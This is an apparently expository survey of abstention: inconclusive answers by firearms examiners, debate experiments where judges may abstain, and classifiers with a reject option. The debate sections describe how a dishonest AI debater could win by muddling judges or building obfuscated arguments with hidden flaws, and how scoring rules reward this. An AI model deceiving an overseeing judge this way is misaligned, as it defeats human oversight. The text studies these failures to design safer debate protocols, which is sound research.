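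A highly skilled examiner could lose a point for correctly seeing a difference that the panel missed. A majority can also share a bad habit. If most laboratories forbade eliminations based on individual marks, the majority would answer "inconclusive" for many clearly different pairs. Dorfman and Valliant describe a less subjective standard, in which a computer measures how similar two sets of marks are and compares the result with thousands of known pairs. "Inconclusive" would be right only when the measured similarity is not much more common in marks from one gun than in marks from two, with a suggested limit of eight times as common. Until such a standard exists, they treat inconclusive answers in studies as potential errors, which produces the wide ranges above.

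Swofford and colleagues, who work at the US standards agency NIST, separate method performance from method conformance and think the dispute has confused the two. Method performance is how well a method's answers distinguish same-gun from different-gun pairs, and measuring it requires knowing which pairs really came from the same gun. Method conformance is whether the examiner followed the method's rules. Under this scheme, an inconclusive answer is never correct or incorrect, but it can be appropriate or inappropriate. If the rules call for an elimination when six features differ, an examiner who finds six differences and answers "inconclusive" has answered inappropriately.

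For performance, they want researchers to publish the full table of answers instead of two error rates. They give an example of two methods that each make 1% false identifications and 1% false eliminations:

| Method | Inconclusive, same source | Inconclusive, different sources |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 10% |

An inconclusive answer from method A quadruples the odds of a different source, while one from method B quadruples the odds of the same source. The error rates do not show this difference.

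The full table is the best way to report results because readers can calculate every other rate from it. Judging conformance is harder because it requires written rules for when to abstain. The people who ran an earlier large firearms experiment concluded that examiners don't interpret AFTE's categories consistently. Without clearer rules, nobody can tell whether a particular inconclusive answer was appropriate. The same is true of raters who are told only to press "unsure" if they can't decide.

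### Separating hesitant examiners from unclear pairs

Luby and Kadane try to divide responsibility for inconclusive answers between the examiners and the pairs they compare, without judging each answer. Suppose eight examiners judge the same four pairs and a quarter of all answers are inconclusive. The abstentions reflect the examiners if two of them abstained every time and the other six never did, but they reflect the pair if all eight abstained on the same one and on no other.

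Real data fall in between, so the researchers measure how much abstention varies from one examiner to another and from one pair to another. The share they attribute to examiners is

examiner variance / (examiner variance + pair variance)

Examiners in these experiments saw different sets of pairs, and some may have received harder ones. To correct for this, the researchers fit a model in which the chance of a conclusive answer is

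1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* + *ζ*))

where *θ* is how readily the examiner reaches conclusions and *ζ* is how readily the pair allows one. They then add the examiners' share of the inconclusive answers to the ordinary errors and call the total a failure rate.

In the fingerprint experiment, the model attributes 20% of inconclusive answers on different-finger pairs to the examiners, which gives a failure rate of 4.2%, compared with a published error rate of 0.1%. For bullets from different guns in the FBI experiment, the model attributes 87% of inconclusive answers to the examiners, even after excluding those who never made eliminations based on individual marks. The remaining examiners have a false identification rate of 0.8% but a failure rate of 51%.

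This is strong evidence that firearms examiners disagree about when to abstain, but weaker evidence that the abstentions were mistakes, because disagreement doesn't show who was right. If half of the examiners guess on a poor pair and the other half abstain, the abstentions are attributed to the examiners, even though abstaining may have been wiser. The method would also fail to detect a bad habit that all examiners shared, since abstentions are attributed to the pair when everyone abstains on it.

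The results also depend on the mix of pairs. If all the pairs are about equally difficult, there is little variance between them, so the examiners' share will be high even if the examiners differ only slightly. For examiners who never made eliminations based on individual marks, the share of inconclusive answers on different-gun pairs attributed to the examiners is 25% under the simple calculation and 99.5% under the model.

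### Do examiners abstain more when they know it is a test?

Examiners in almost all of these experiments knew that researchers would check their answers. They had a reason to answer "inconclusive" on hard pairs, because the usual counting rules don't treat that answer as an error. Luby and Kadane add that participants probably knew a low rate of false identifications would help their profession in court, which would make some of their abstentions strategic. If so, the experiments understate the error rate in real cases, where examiners may give verdicts on pairs they would have called inconclusive in a test.

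But examiners might also be bolder in an experiment, since a mistake can't send anyone to prison. The 2023 proficiency test shows that knowing about a test doesn't guarantee caution. Three of the test bullets came from a different gun of the same type as the known gun. On these bullets, 48% of the 280 examiners' answers were "inconclusive" and 19% were false identifications, which made up 37% of the conclusive answers. Some examiners had assumed that at least one bullet had to match.

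The best evidence on examiners who don't know they are being tested comes from Houston's crime laboratory, which has mixed mock cases into its ordinary work since 2015. They serve the same purpose as gold questions in paid labeling. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) covers 51 of these cases. The examiners made no false identifications or false eliminations, but 40.3% of the results were inconclusive. The table compares the inconclusive rates for cartridge cases alone with those from the two announced experiments.

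| Experiment | Did examiners know? | Same gun | Different guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guyll and colleagues | Yes | 6.5% | 35.9% |
| Monson and colleagues | Yes | 23.9% | 50.6% |
| Neuman and colleagues | No | 5.2% | 66.2% |

These figures don't clearly show that examiners abstain more when they know they are being tested. They don't rule it out either, because the Houston laboratory deliberately chose some difficult items and a second examiner checked every comparison. The two announced experiments also differ by about 15 percentage points or more in both columns, so the choice of guns and ammunition could easily hide an effect of awareness.

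To measure that effect, a laboratory would have to test examiners on equally difficult pairs and identify a random half of the pairs to them as tests. Houston's program already runs unannounced tests.

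## Debate judges paid to abstain unless sure

If a debate judge may abstain, the side with the weaker case may do better by leaving the judge unsure than by trying to win. Most debate experiments require the judge to pick a side. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let judges abstain and raised the pay for doing so partway through the experiment.

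### Stories, arguments and a slider

The judges answered questions about short stories, choosing between one right and one wrong answer. In one story, an alien ship has captured some humans, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The argument for the wrong answer was that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. The counter-argument was that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

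People wrote all the arguments, standing in for AI debaters. The opening arguments came from an earlier experiment, and the researchers hired professional writers to add counter-arguments. The main task went as follows:

1. The judge saw the question, both answers and some quotations from the story, and had up to five minutes to consult the story itself. In one condition the judge also read an argument for each answer.
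2. The judge moved a slider with seven positions. The two ends meant complete confidence in one answer and the middle meant abstaining. The slider started in the middle, so a judge who left it alone abstained.
3. The judge then saw more quotations and, in the condition with arguments, the counter-arguments, and answered again.

The researchers hired 32 judges for a pilot and kept the 16 who did best when they could read the story. The results therefore describe fairly skilled judges.

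### Where abstaining starts to pay

The bonus for each question depended on the slider's position:

| Slider position | First scheme: right | First scheme: wrong | Second scheme: right | Second scheme: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completely confident | $0.60 | −$0.60 | $0.45 | −$0.55 |
| Moderately confident | $0.45 | −$0.30 | $0.40 | −$0.33 |
| Slightly confident | $0.30 | −$0.05 | $0.35 | −$0.17 |
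| Abstain | $0.15 | $0.15 | $0.20 | $0.20 |

Let *p* be the judge's chance of being right. Under the first scheme, a slightly confident answer earns as much as an abstention when

0.30*p* − 0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.15

which gives *p* = 0.20/0.35, or 57%. Under the second scheme the equation is

0.35*p* − 0.17(1 − *p*) = 0.20

and *p* = 0.37/0.52, or 71%.

Parrish and colleagues give 60% and 75% as the thresholds for answering because they calculated expected pay at five-point intervals, and these are the first values at which answering pays more than abstaining. Similarly, they give 70% and 85% as the thresholds for complete confidence, which actually pays best above 67% and 81%. In terms of Chow's rule, the second scheme lowered the cost of an abstention from 0.43 to 0.29 times the cost of an error.

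The first scheme gave judges very little reason to abstain. With two possible answers, nobody's confidence should be below 50%, so abstaining paid only for judges between 50% and 57% sure. A judge with no idea lost only 2.5 cents on average by guessing, compared with 11 cents under the second scheme.

### Results

The table gives the percentage of judgments of each kind.

| Condition | Payment scheme | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
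|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arguments, first judgment | First | 74.8 | 17.1 | 8.0 |
| No arguments, first judgment | Second | 63.3 | 13.7 | 23.0 |
| Arguments, first judgment | First | 72.8 | 20.4 | 6.8 |
| Arguments, first judgment | Second | 60.6 | 13.3 | 26.1 |
| No arguments, second judgment | First | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| No arguments, second judgment | Second | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| Counter-arguments, second judgment | First | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
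| Counter-arguments, second judgment | Second | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

Under the first scheme, judges who read debate arguments were right slightly less often than judges who read only the quotations and the story, though the difference could be due to chance. Excluding abstentions, accuracy didn't depend significantly on the arguments, the payment scheme or whether the judgment was the first or second, but the payment scheme did significantly change where judges put the slider.

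### What the extra abstentions removed

If the questions and judges were otherwise alike under both schemes, comparing the rows shows which verdicts the extra abstentions replaced. In the first judgment without arguments, abstentions rose by 15 points, while right answers fell by 11.5 and wrong ones by 3.4. So about 23% of the verdicts that judges gave up would have been wrong, compared with 19% of all verdicts under the first scheme. This is little better than abstaining at random.

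| Judgment | Rise in abstentions | Fall in right answers | Fall in wrong answers | Share wrong among verdicts given up | Share wrong among all verdicts, first scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, no arguments | 15.0 | 11.5 | 3.4 | 23% | 19% |
| First, with arguments | 19.3 | 12.2 | 7.1 | 37% | 22% |
| Second, no arguments | 11.9 | 8.1 | 3.8 | 32% | 19% |
| Second, with counter-arguments | 14.9 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 50% | 22% |

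A calibrated judge who moves from the first payment scheme to the second gives up the verdicts they are 57% to 71% sure of, so between 29% and 43% of those verdicts should be wrong. Without arguments, the error rate among the verdicts given up at the first judgment was below this range, so judges were giving up verdicts that would have earned them money. With arguments, it was within the range. After the counter-arguments, the verdicts that judges gave up were no more accurate than chance.

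Reading both sides may therefore have helped judges notice which questions they were likely to get wrong, even though it didn't help them find the right answer. The evidence for this benefit is thin, because the researchers found no significant interaction between arguments and payment in either analysis.

The two schemes also ran in separate rounds, so the later questions may have been harder or easier, and the judges had more practice by then. Even small differences between the rounds could affect the comparison. If the old payments would have produced two points more wrong answers and two points fewer right ones on the later questions, the share of wrong verdicts in the first row would be 36% instead of 23%.

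### Why judges avoided abstaining

Parrish and colleagues changed the payments because judges reported more confidence than expected. They had also surveyed the 32 judges about the pilot, and 28 replied. Several said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to appear indecisive or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct.

Besides using financial incentives, the researchers told judges that deciding when to abstain was a key part of the task and that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly. They also promised not to disqualify anyone for abstaining often. Judges could reasonably have worried about this, since the researchers were about to drop half of them based on performance.

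Abstentions roughly tripled, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the payments from that of the messages. Judges who had thought of abstention as failure might have abstained more after the messages alone. Messages also cost less than payments, so designers could try them first. The judges' explanations differ from Krosnick's account of survey respondents who choose "no opinion" to save effort. These judges could abstain without effort because the slider started at that position, but many moved it anyway to look competent or to do what they thought the researchers wanted.

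### Writers who gained from a judge's doubt

The writers' pay also depended on the judges' decisions. A writer defending a right answer earned $0.20 for each judge who chose it, while a writer defending a wrong answer earned $0.75 for each judge who chose it or abstained. The higher rate compensated for the harder job, but paying for abstentions meant that a writer could earn as much by confusing a judge into abstaining as by persuading one.

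Suppose a clear lie persuades 30% of judges and leaves 10% undecided, while the other 60% reject it. A muddled argument persuades only 10% but leaves 60% undecided. On average, the writer earns 30 cents per judge from the clear lie and 52.5 cents from the muddled argument.

If an abstention counts as a win for the dishonest side, making judges more cautious makes it easier for a dishonest debater to win. Under forced choice, the dishonest debater has to bring the judge's confidence in the right answer below 50%. If judges abstain whenever they are less than 71% sure, lowering their confidence from 80% to 70% is enough.

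Writers in this experiment were probably less tempted to confuse judges than the payments suggest. Bonuses depended on the pilot's final judgment, which judges made after up to five minutes with the story, so the confusion had to last even after they looked at the text. The researchers examined a sample of the arguments and found that some writers on the wrong side had quoted facts out of context or lied. But they rated these arguments above 7 out of 10 on average, and 85% of the wrong side's counter-arguments clearly replied to the other side. The writers don't seem to have relied on confusing judges, though the ratings weren't designed to detect this. An AI debater trained on thousands of such payoffs has many more chances to discover that confusing judges works.

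### How to score an abstention

Anyone who trains debaters has to decide how many points each side gets when the judge abstains. The table uses the same clear lie and muddled argument, with debaters getting 1 point for winning a verdict and 0 for losing one.

| An abstention counts as | Liar's average score with a clear lie | Liar's average score with a muddle | Honest debater's average score against the muddle |
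|---|---|---|---|
| A loss for both | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| A draw, half a point each | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| A win for the liar | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| A win for the honest debater | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

If abstentions are scored as draws, a debater who expects to lose can gain by confusing the judge, since half a point is better than none. Forcing judges to choose doesn't remove this incentive if undecided judges guess at random, because each side still gets half a point on average. The debate training by Kenton and colleagues creates the same incentive, since a judge that splits its eight votes evenly gives both players 0.5.

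If an abstention counts as a loss for both debaters, the liar does better with a clear lie than by muddling the debate. But the honest debater then loses points when its opponent causes an abstention. Both debaters also do better if the judge reaches a verdict, so neither has a reason to point out when the evidence is too weak to support one. And if training rewards a debater for the gap between the two scores, the liar again does better by muddling the debate, because it then trails by only 0.20 points instead of the 0.30 it trails by with a clear lie.

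The rule in the last row of the table has the best incentives, but it requires knowing which debater is honest, and a designer who knew that wouldn't need a debate. In practice, the designer can only count abstentions in favor of a role. In many recent experiments, one debater proposes a solution and the other criticizes it. If abstentions count for the critic, the critic can defeat a correct solution by making it look doubtful. If they count for the proposer, a wrong solution wins when it is too complicated to check.

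Restricting what debaters can submit may reduce the problem. In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic's replies grew much longer, and the critic won almost every debate because the AI judge favored long answers. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers note that the limits also stop a critic from giving a detailed explanation that could help the judge.

### Flaws that neither side can find

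In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that nobody could locate, which they call an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of smaller primes. The honest debater shows this with a standard test that doesn't find its factors. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X, and so has none at all. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge for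 long, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is much harder than the test. They found the arguments in their physics debates harder to tell from honest ones.

To build an obfuscated argument for a false conclusion, a debater can:

1. Pick a related claim that has about a 50% chance of being true.
2. Assert both that the claim is true and that it implies the conclusion. At least one of these assertions is false, but it isn't clear which.
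3. Defend each assertion in the same way, with a new claim that has about a 50% chance of being true.

In the formal logic version, every stage has exactly one false step, which is equally likely to be any of the steps. Two rounds produce four steps and ten rounds produce 1,024. A judge who checks 20 of the 1,024 at random has about a 2% chance of finding the error.

A judge who abstains when unsure would abstain on some honest arguments as well as obfuscated ones. Abstaining seems right for an obfuscated argument, because the judge can't tell whether it is sound, but a long, correct argument can look the same. Its author says that every step is probably fine, the opponent says that there is a mistake somewhere, and each step the judge checks turns out to be correct. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement over any final step was between roughly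 100% and 96%. They note that siding with the honest debater often required the judge to be at least 99% confident, which they consider unrealistic.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the debater making the argument, called the prover, loses if neither side can find a flaw. The prover breaks the argument into smaller claims, and the other debater, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. The prover wins only by showing that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. So if the prover has written code that fails in a way neither side can identify, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the code works, and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is too low.

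Some correct arguments also lose. Suppose an argument works only if all 100 of its independent steps are right. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, the argument has about a 90% chance, but if each has a 99% chance, the argument has only about a 37% chance. The conclusion depends on a difference in probability that few judges could assess. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable. They prove that, under their assumptions, an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average without much more computation. An honest prover with only an unstable argument loses, which they accept for the sake of safety.

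Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the method with small language models on reading questions like those Parrish and colleagues used. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities, but its scores fluctuated without steady improvement. In a sample transcript, its estimates stayed near 50% for every claim, which amounts to abstaining on the whole argument. The models had at most eight billion parameters and often produced subclaims unrelated to the original question, so the result is weak evidence about stronger models. It does show that asking for probabilities instead of verdicts can give a designer no more information than a blank answer would.

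Debaters' statements of uncertainty need careful scoring too. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says 98% while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If whoever gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score the probabilities themselves, penalizing a confident mistake far more than a cautious one. If each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome, the honest debater averages −0.10 and the dishonest one −0.18.

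### How newer experiments record doubt

Debate experiments with human judges now commonly combine a forced choice with a confidence rating. This gets around judges' reluctance to abstain, because they never have to admit that they can't decide. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between two AI models, but fell slightly after they heard from a single AI advisor.

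Judges were overconfident in both conditions, especially when they reported more than 80% confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after a single advisor. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so the ratings after a single advisor were worse than no information if read as probabilities. A designer who used them to decide when judges should abstain would have kept many wrong verdicts.

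Carro and colleagues counted low-confidence verdicts as abstentions after the judging was done. Human judges were right 61.3% of the time after debates. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. The discarded verdicts must have been right about 56% of the time, little better than guesses. But the verdicts that met the cutoff were still wrong a quarter of the time, so a designer who needs 90% accuracy can't simply set the cutoff at 90.

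When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts after a debate, a simple majority was right 62.5% of the time and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%. In all of these cases, the debaters had nothing to gain from lowering the judge's confidence. If their training reward depended on that confidence, the incentives in the payoff table would apply again.

Experiments with AI judges vary more. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had AI judges label answers to programming and logic problems as correct or incorrect, with no third option. The critic could agree with the proposer and both could win, so it had no need to cast doubt on a correct answer. In three of five pairings of debaters and judges, adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was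 no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked claims less often once a critic had spoken. The researchers didn't train the debaters, so they didn't test whether these rules would keep a critic honest under pressure to win.

In a different kind of debate, several models discuss a question and settle on an answer together. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (Bilgin, Sami and Licato, 2026), each model reported its confidence from 1 to 5. When no answer had a majority, the one with the highest average confidence won. If answers tied on average confidence, the system picked one of them at random. Someone reading the final answer would not know that the models had failed to agree.

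The AI judge in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) could declare a tie. It read each debate twice, with the sides in opposite orders, and the researchers averaged the two scores to cancel any preference for the side that speaks first or second. But averaging makes ties harder to interpret. A judge that always favors the first speaker will pick a different side each time, so it will get the same average as a judge that found the sides evenly matched both times. Keeping both verdicts would distinguish the two cases.

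## Classifiers with a reject option

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as comments into toxic and harmless ones. Since Chow's work on bank checks, engineers have built classifiers that can abstain, an ability they call a reject option. A classifier usually computes an answer to every case, and a separate rule determines whether that answer is released. Researchers can therefore check the withheld answers to see whether the classifier was right to abstain, whereas a debate judge who abstains may never have settled on an answer.

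### One function answers and another decides whether to

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a classifier with a reject option as a pair of functions, *f* and *g*. For a case *x*, *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer and *g*(*x*) is either 1 or 0. The system gives its answer when *g*(*x*) = 1 and replies "don't know" when *g*(*x*) = 0. This setup is known as selective prediction.

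In most systems, *g* compares a confidence score with a threshold. A neural network that assigns 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox" has a score of 0.7, so it answers "cat" if the threshold is 0.6 and abstains if it is 0.8.

Suppose a classifier labels ten chatbot replies as harmful or harmless. The table lists the replies in order of the classifier's confidence, highest first. Each row shows what happens if the designer sets the threshold at that row's confidence, so that the classifier judges only that reply and those above it.

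| Confidence | Label correct? | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Yes | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Yes | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Yes | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.92 | No | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.84 | Yes | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 0.77 | Yes | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 0.70 | No | 80% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.61 | Yes | 90% | 22% | 22% |
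| 0.55 | No | 100% | 30% | 30% |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. A designer who can accept a 15% error rate would set the threshold at 0.77 and get verdicts on seven replies. A slightly stricter threshold would raise the error rate, because it would drop correct labels and keep the mistake made with 0.92 confidence.

The last column shows the same ten labels with the three mistakes at the bottom. With that ranking, the classifier could judge seven replies without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between the actual and perfect curves the selective-classification gap.

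### Accurate classifiers that rank their errors badly

Accuracy depends only on *f*, but the gap also depends on the confidence score. A classifier that is 90% accurate, with its errors spread evenly over all levels of confidence, has a selective risk of 10% at any coverage. A classifier that is 80% accurate but least confident about its errors can judge 80% of cases without error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured how much the choice of score matters on ImageNet, a large collection of photos. Using the same network, they compared its score for its top answer with a score based on how much its output varied when they randomly switched off parts of it. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the top-answer score and more than 20% with the other.

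A classifier can rank cases badly when it relies on a cue that usually works. A network that recognizes water birds mainly by the water behind them may be confidently wrong about a duck in a field. Rabanser and Papernot list other sources of the gap, including inherently ambiguous cases, a network too simple for the task, and changes in the cases after training.

Better calibration does little to fix the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot rescaled the scores of three networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 categories. This brought confidence closer to accuracy but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the photos' ranking. Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes, as a test. If it predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence score does, the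 ranking can still improve.

The same problem affects language models. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions and withheld the least confident answers. At the same coverage, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong when they measured confidence by the probability the model gave its answer, and 85% were wrong when they sampled several answers and measured how much the meanings differed. Training the models to answer more accurately often made their own confidence signals worse, but it still lowered selective risk in 81 of 90 comparisons because the models gave fewer wrong answers.

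### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

In the example, a threshold of 0.77 gave an error rate of 14%, but the next ten replies could turn out quite differently. Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold that keeps the true selective risk below a target with high probability:

1. Choose a target, such as 5%, and an acceptable chance *δ* of missing it.
2. Take labeled cases that the classifier did not train on and sort them by confidence.
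3. Try a threshold and count the errors among the cases above it. Then calculate an upper limit *b*, the error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors would be only *δ*.
4. If *b* is below the target, try a lower threshold to increase coverage. Otherwise, try a higher one.
5. Repeat, halving the range of possible thresholds each time. With 5,000 cases this takes 13 tries. Each try is another chance to be fooled by luck, so use *δ*/13 instead of *δ* in step 3.

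If there are no errors among *n* cases, *b* is the solution of

(1 − *b*)^*n* = *δ*

For a single threshold with a 5% target and *δ* = 0.05, 59 cases without an error are enough, because 0.95^59 is about 0.048. With one error, it takes 93 cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method with *δ* = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of photos, their network was about 93.5% accurate. With a target error rate of 1%, it answered 78.6% of new photos and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which was much harder, the network answered only 21% of the photos with a target of 2%.

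Later methods extend this approach to other measures of error and other ways of searching for a threshold. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes one called Learn-Then-Test. This method tests the hypothesis that the risk at each threshold is too high, and allows the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. It also corrects for the number of thresholds tested.

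Conformal risk control, a related family of methods, originally limited the average loss over all cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that selective risk is harder to limit because it is a ratio in which the number of accepted cases is uncertain. Its guarantee covers the risk, the share of cases accepted and the system's usefulness together. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) deals with risks that rise and fall as the threshold moves, as in the table above.

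The 2017 calculation still works well for right-or-wrong verdicts. Zhou and Wang (2026, *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*) compared it with older and newer formulas, and with the common shortcut of choosing the lowest threshold whose error rate on the held-out cases meets the target. In simulations with 200 held-out cases and a 5% target, the shortcut missed the target in 49% to 73% of trials. The shortcut favors thresholds at which the held-out cases happened to contain few errors, so the error rate tends to be higher on new cases.

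The exact calculation never missed the target in these simulations, but with a 5% target the system abstained on more than 99% of cases. Zhou and Wang allowed a 10% chance of failure and divided it among 200 possible thresholds, so a threshold needed at least 149 accepted cases to qualify, even if none of them were errors. An older, looser formula would have required 1,520. A designer who wants a strict guarantee therefore needs many labeled cases, which are expensive if only experts can label them.

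### Groups that lose when the average improves

These guarantees apply to the average over all accepted cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examines the effects on particular groups, using five datasets in which classifiers tend to rely on a misleading cue. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photos, for example, only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photos show blond men, so a classifier can learn to treat looking male as evidence against being blond.

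| Dataset | Task | Group with the lowest accuracy | Its accuracy as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Is this person blond? | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Water birds on land | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Does this X-ray show fluid around the lung? | Patients with fluid but no support device | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Is this comment toxic? | Toxic comments that mention a Christian identity | Rose and fell |
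| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | "Neither" pairs containing a word such as "never" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where every group benefited, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group and from 77% to 95% for the second worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

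A classifier's accuracy on one group can fall while its average accuracy rises. In an invented example, a classifier judges the hair color of 100 blond men and 900 other people, and the designer then raises the threshold.

| | Right, all judged | Wrong, all judged | Accuracy | Right, stricter threshold | Wrong, stricter threshold | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 40 | 60 | 40% | 15 | 35 | 30% |
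| Everyone else | 855 | 45 | 95% | 693 | 7 | 99% |
| Total | 895 | 105 | 89.5% | 708 | 42 | 94.4% |

For blond men, the cue points to the wrong answer, so the more a man's appearance fits it, the more confident the classifier is that he isn't blond. The classifier is right mostly when the cue is weak and its confidence is low, so a stricter threshold removes many of its correct answers. Jones and colleagues prove that, for many symmetric distributions of confidence, including bell curves, a stricter threshold raises a group's accuracy that starts above 50% and lowers accuracy that starts below it.

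They also compared each classifier with an imaginary one that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spreads its abstentions without regard to group. In the invented example, blond men's accuracy would then rise to 57%. On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially better with the imaginary classifier than with the real one.

Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, which is a support device, so a patient with fluid and no device may be untreated. If the classifier confidently clears such patients, it will not refer them to a doctor, because it abstains only on cases where it is unsure.

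More recent results show a similar imbalance. Zhou and Wang set a single threshold for a detector of AI-generated images, targeting a 20% error rate. Among the images the detector judged, it passed at most 2% of fakes from the generators BigGAN and GLIDE as real, but 23% to 30% of those from Midjourney and VQDM.

Jones and colleagues partly remedied this by training the classifier to minimize its loss on whichever group it currently handles worst. This made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as abstentions increased. The method needs group labels during training, so it can't protect unlabeled groups.

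### When the cases change after the threshold is set

All these guarantees assume that the held-out cases and the new ones are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and split them at random. This assumption fails if a company sets the threshold on English comments and then uses the classifier on Spanish ones.

Zhou and Wang measured the effect with detectors that use sound recordings to find faults in seven types of machine. The detectors were weak, so the target was a lenient error rate of at most 40%, with an allowed 10% chance of missing it. When the held-out and new recordings came from the same mix of machines, the system missed the target in 0% to 2% of runs. When the new recordings came from machine types not in the held-out set, it missed the target in 18% to 26% of runs for three of the four scoring methods. With one of these three methods, it missed the target in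 63% of the runs that tested it on valves and in none of the others.

One approach is to set a threshold for each known group and use the strictest one everywhere. In simulations with a 10% target, this cut the failure rate from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. This approach also gives no guarantee for a group that wasn't in the held-out data.

A change in the cases can also make the classifier worse at ranking them by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found that the selective-classification gap widened as they distorted photos more severely, and when a cancer detector received images from a different hospital. Resetting the threshold isn't enough to fix this, because the classifier is confident about cases it gets wrong. The coverage figure may not reveal the problem either, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the released verdicts.

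### Finding out what the classifier would have answered

Two systems can be hard to compare when they differ in both selective risk and coverage. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% it was most confident about. They therefore compare systems at the same coverage, which requires at least one of the systems to have an adjustable threshold.

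Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, instead evaluate a classifier by its counterfactual score, which is how well it would have done if it had answered everything. A developer can calculate this score by recording and checking every answer, including those withheld. An outside auditor often can't see the withheld answers and has to treat them as missing data.

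The auditor can still estimate the score if the classifier sometimes answers the kinds of cases it usually skips. In an example from Choe and colleagues, two classifiers, A and B, each get 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones. Both answer every easy case correctly. On the hard cases, both abstain at random 80% of the time. When they answer a hard case, A is right 80% of the time and B 60%.

| | A | B |
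|---|---|---|
| Hard cases answered | 10 | 10 |
| Right answers to hard cases | 8 | 6 |
| Selective accuracy | 58/60 = 97% | 56/60 = 93% |
| Counterfactual accuracy | (50 + 8 × 5)/100 = 90% | (50 + 6 × 5)/100 = 80% |

The classifier answers one in five hard cases, so each one it answers counts as five. The general formula counts each correct answer as 1 divided by the chance that the classifier would answer such a case, adds these values, and divides the sum by the number of cases.

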